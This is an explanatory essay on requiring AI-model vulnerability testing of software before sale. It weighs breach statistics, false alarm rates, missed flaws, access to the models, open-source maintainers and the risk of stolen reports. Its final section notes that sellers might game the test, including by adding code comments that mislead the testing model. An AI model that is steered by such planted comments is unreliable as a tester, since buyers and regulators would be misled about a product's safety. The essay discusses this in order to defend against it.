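A good testing rule would have an independent tester search for flaws, make the seller repair the serious ones before the sale, and set a deadline for the rest. If the rule required only a search, a seller could comply while leaving many known flaws unrepaired. Requiring sellers to repair everything they find would delay releases over trivial bugs and reward sellers who search badly.

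Anthropic's new waiting periods would be a reasonable starting point for those deadlines. The company allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as programs that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a technical standard that many products share. Its experience also suggests that deadlines slip. In November, it gave maintainers another 30 days for some serious flaws that had passed the old 90-day limit without publication.

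Buyers should care more about whether flaws get fixed than about how many were found. A seller who found 300 flaws and fixed 290 within a month is probably a safer choice than one who found 10 and fixed 2. AI should help with repairs too, since Anthropic includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can. Somebody who knows the program still has to check that the patch works.

### Many break-ins don't start with a software flaw

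An attacker with a stolen password can log in to a program that has no vulnerabilities. Verizon studied more than 22,000 breaches, mostly from 2025, and found that 31 percent began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20 percent in its previous report. Exploitation was the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Phishing accounted for 16 percent and misused credentials for 13 percent. Another 6 percent began with pretexting, in which a criminal invents a story to win someone's trust, often over the phone.

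Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports a very similar share for exploits in its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Exploits began 32 percent of the intrusions it investigated in 2025, followed by voice phishing at 11 percent and access left over from an earlier break-in at 10 percent. Email phishing fell to 6 percent, from 14 percent a year earlier. For ransomware, an earlier break-in was the most common starting point, at 30 percent.

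These averages hide large differences between industries, systems and quarters. SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's figures for cloud systems, where exploits were rare and voice phishing was the most common method, at 23 percent. Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026) reports that a wave of attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint raised the share of exploits in Cisco Talos's cases, and that the share fell again after customers got emergency patches.

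| Cases | Share that began with or involved an exploited vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Verizon, all industries | 31% |
| Verizon, manufacturing | 38% |
| Verizon, education | 34% |
| Verizon, finance and insurance | 22% |
| Verizon, healthcare | 20% |
| Mandiant, all intrusions in 2025 | 32% |
| Mandiant, cloud systems (SecurityWeek) | 6% |
| Cisco Talos, 2025 peak (Help Net Security) | 62% |
| Cisco Talos, first quarter of 2026 (Help Net Security) | 18% |

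By the second quarter of 2026, phishing appeared in more than half of Cisco Talos's cases and abuse of login systems in 65 percent, according to IT-Online. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers misused credentials at some stage of 39 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data, three times the share that began with credential misuse.

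On Verizon's figures, a perfect test of every product would have prevented at most about a third of breaches. If a test found 85 percent of the flaws that attackers use and sellers fixed them all, the limit would be about 26 percent. The real benefit would be smaller, because some attackers would find another way in. A factory would gain more than a hospital, and a company that keeps everything in the cloud might gain little.

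Customers are slow to install patches, and attackers often use flaws that already have one. This is a reason to test products before release, when customers don't yet have anything to patch, rather than another reason to doubt the tests.

Testers could also examine a product's default settings. Verizon found that suppliers and other outside companies took almost eight months to fix half of their weak passwords and badly set permissions in the cloud. Only 23 percent of these companies had completely fixed missing or poorly secured multi-factor authentication. A seller can prevent some of these problems by rejecting weak passwords and requiring multi-factor authentication from the start. But a product test can't stop a criminal from phoning the help desk and talking an employee into resetting a password.

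### False alarms

The dashboard shows that outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent. But the confirmed findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they affect code that people can't normally reach.

The models have been less reliable about severity. By May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings initially rated high or critical. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that 90.6 percent were real, but reviewers confirmed only 62.4 percent as high or critical. If a rule blocked sales based on the model's own severity ratings, more than a third of the findings blocking a sale might not be serious enough to justify it.

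Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had a much worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had published 34 by early November. He had assessed 25 of those so far, and judged that 19 (76 percent) weren't vulnerabilities and 6 were real but of low severity.

Part of the difference may be that curl's reports came through a scanner that doesn't require a human to check its findings first. Maintainers may also be stricter than outside firms about which bugs count as vulnerabilities. But a well-written program should produce a higher share of false alarms anyway. Suppose a model finds every real flaw and also raises 20 false alarms in any program of a given size. If a carelessly written program has 300 real flaws, 94 percent of the model's reports will be right, compared with only 23 percent for a carefully written program with 6,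 even though the model is equally good in both cases. These numbers are invented, but the percentages are close to both results.

The makers of good software may therefore spend most of a test dismissing reports. It would be unfair to judge a product by its number of unchecked reports.

### Missed flaws

It is harder to know what a test misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. CyberGym suggests that the best models miss up to 15 percent of flaws. If a product has ten flaws and a model has an independent 85 percent chance of finding each one, it will find all ten only about 20 percent of the time. A seller could fix everything in the tester's report and still have about an 80 percent chance of shipping at least one flaw.

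The real rate is probably worse, since a benchmark can contain only flaws that somebody has already found.

A tester can estimate how many flaws remain by using two models, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking and recapturing fish. Suppose one model finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The second model found 60 percent of the first model's flaws, so its own 30 are perhaps 60 percent of the total, which would be 50. Together the models found 46, which leaves about 4. This estimate will usually be too low, because both models tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, but a buyer would still learn more from it than from a pass alone.

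Human testers miss flaws too, and comparisons with AI have had mixed results. Stanford's ARTEMIS outperformed most of the human testers it was compared with, but in Wiz's investigation a person quickly found what an agent had missed. For an important product it makes sense to use both, with the model searching widely and a person looking at how the product would be used.

### Who gets the best models

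A rule that requires testing with the best models could shut out sellers who can't get them, but access has widened. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Glasswing began with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its access programmes into three tiers in October 2026. Security professionals can apply for a version of Claude with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, but a small seller with no security staff may have trouble qualifying.

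Not every seller needs direct access, though. A few accredited testers could have it and run the tests for everyone, which would also mean fewer people to vet. Many attackers can't get restricted models either, so a test with the best openly available model gives a fair idea of the attacks a product faces today. Such a test is less useful for a product that customers will keep for ten years, because attackers will have much better models long before then.

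### Small sellers

A small company has to pay for checking the results as well as for the search itself. Suppose a model finds 300 possible flaws and a programmer needs two hours to check each one. That takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one programmer, before anyone fixes anything. A company with 200 programmers could easily absorb that work, but a company with three would have to stop most other work.

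Exempting small companies would be simple, but it would leave out many of the neglected products that AI makes worth attacking. It would be better to base the testing requirement on what the software does, so that a three-person company selling patient records software has to test it while a large company selling a screensaver doesn't. A regulator could then limit the first test to the parts that outsiders can reach, and pay people to check the results for companies that can't afford it.

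### Software that nobody sells

Open-source programs are the hardest case for a rule about purchases. A company that sells a product built partly on OpenSSL can test the OpenSSL code, but OpenSSL's maintainers haven't sold the company anything and don't have to fix the flaws it finds.

More tests could make their situation worse. longform.social quotes a May 2026 update in which Anthropic admitted that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic couldn't keep up either. By October, its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000.

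Anthropic's OSS Scanner is a free service that periodically searches the code of projects that ask for it. Gooding (2026) writes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the reports come with proposed fixes. Garrity objects that this shifts the work of checking onto maintainers, and curl's results support his objection. But maintainers have to opt in, and Poireault reports that some had asked for everything in bulk. Anthropic sent them nearly 5,000 unverified reports.

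A compulsory test would make the problem worse if every seller tested the same free code separately. Anthropic alone recorded more than 1,600 duplicates among its own findings, and a thousand sellers using similar models would produce far more. Sellers should have to check a shared list before reporting a flaw, and include a tested patch when they report it to the maintainer. A company that makes money from a free program can reasonably pay for some of its repairs.

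### Stolen reports

A full test report explains where each flaw is and how to reproduce it. If a regulator collected such reports for thousands of products, spies and criminals would want to steal them, because the reports would save them the work of finding flaws and separating real ones from false alarms.

Cheap AI makes any single report less valuable, since an attacker may be able to find the same flaw for a few hundred dollars. But a large collection would still save a thief a lot of work, and they could start immediately with the most important systems.

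The safest course is not to build the collection. A regulator could rely on the same short summary buyers get. The seller and the tester could keep the technical details and delete the instructions for reproducing a flaw once customers have had time to patch it. Publishing a digital fingerprint of each report, as Anthropic does, would stop anyone from rewriting it unnoticed.

But secrecy makes the results harder to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the early figures and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Buyers would have the same complaint about a certificate that no outsider could examine. An independent auditor would address much of that complaint by visiting the seller's premises to read a random sample of full reports, without creating a new archive.

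### Preparing for the test

If sellers know which model the tester will use, they will run it themselves beforehand. This is mostly good, because a seller who finds and fixes 50 flaws before the official test has already done what the rule was meant to achieve, and the test then only confirms it.

Preparing for the test becomes a problem when it doesn't make the product safer. A seller could submit a version with the risky features switched off, as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests. It could fix only the kinds of flaw that one model is good at finding. It could also make its code harder for a model to follow, or add comments that mislead the model about what the code does.

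Regulators can make most of this unprofitable by having the tester download the product as an ordinary customer would, confirm that it matches the version that passed, and sometimes repeat the test with a model the seller didn't expect. Some sellers would still pass with a product that handles the test better than it resists real attacks. Surprise retests after the sale would catch some of them, provided failing one costs the seller more than a proper test would have.
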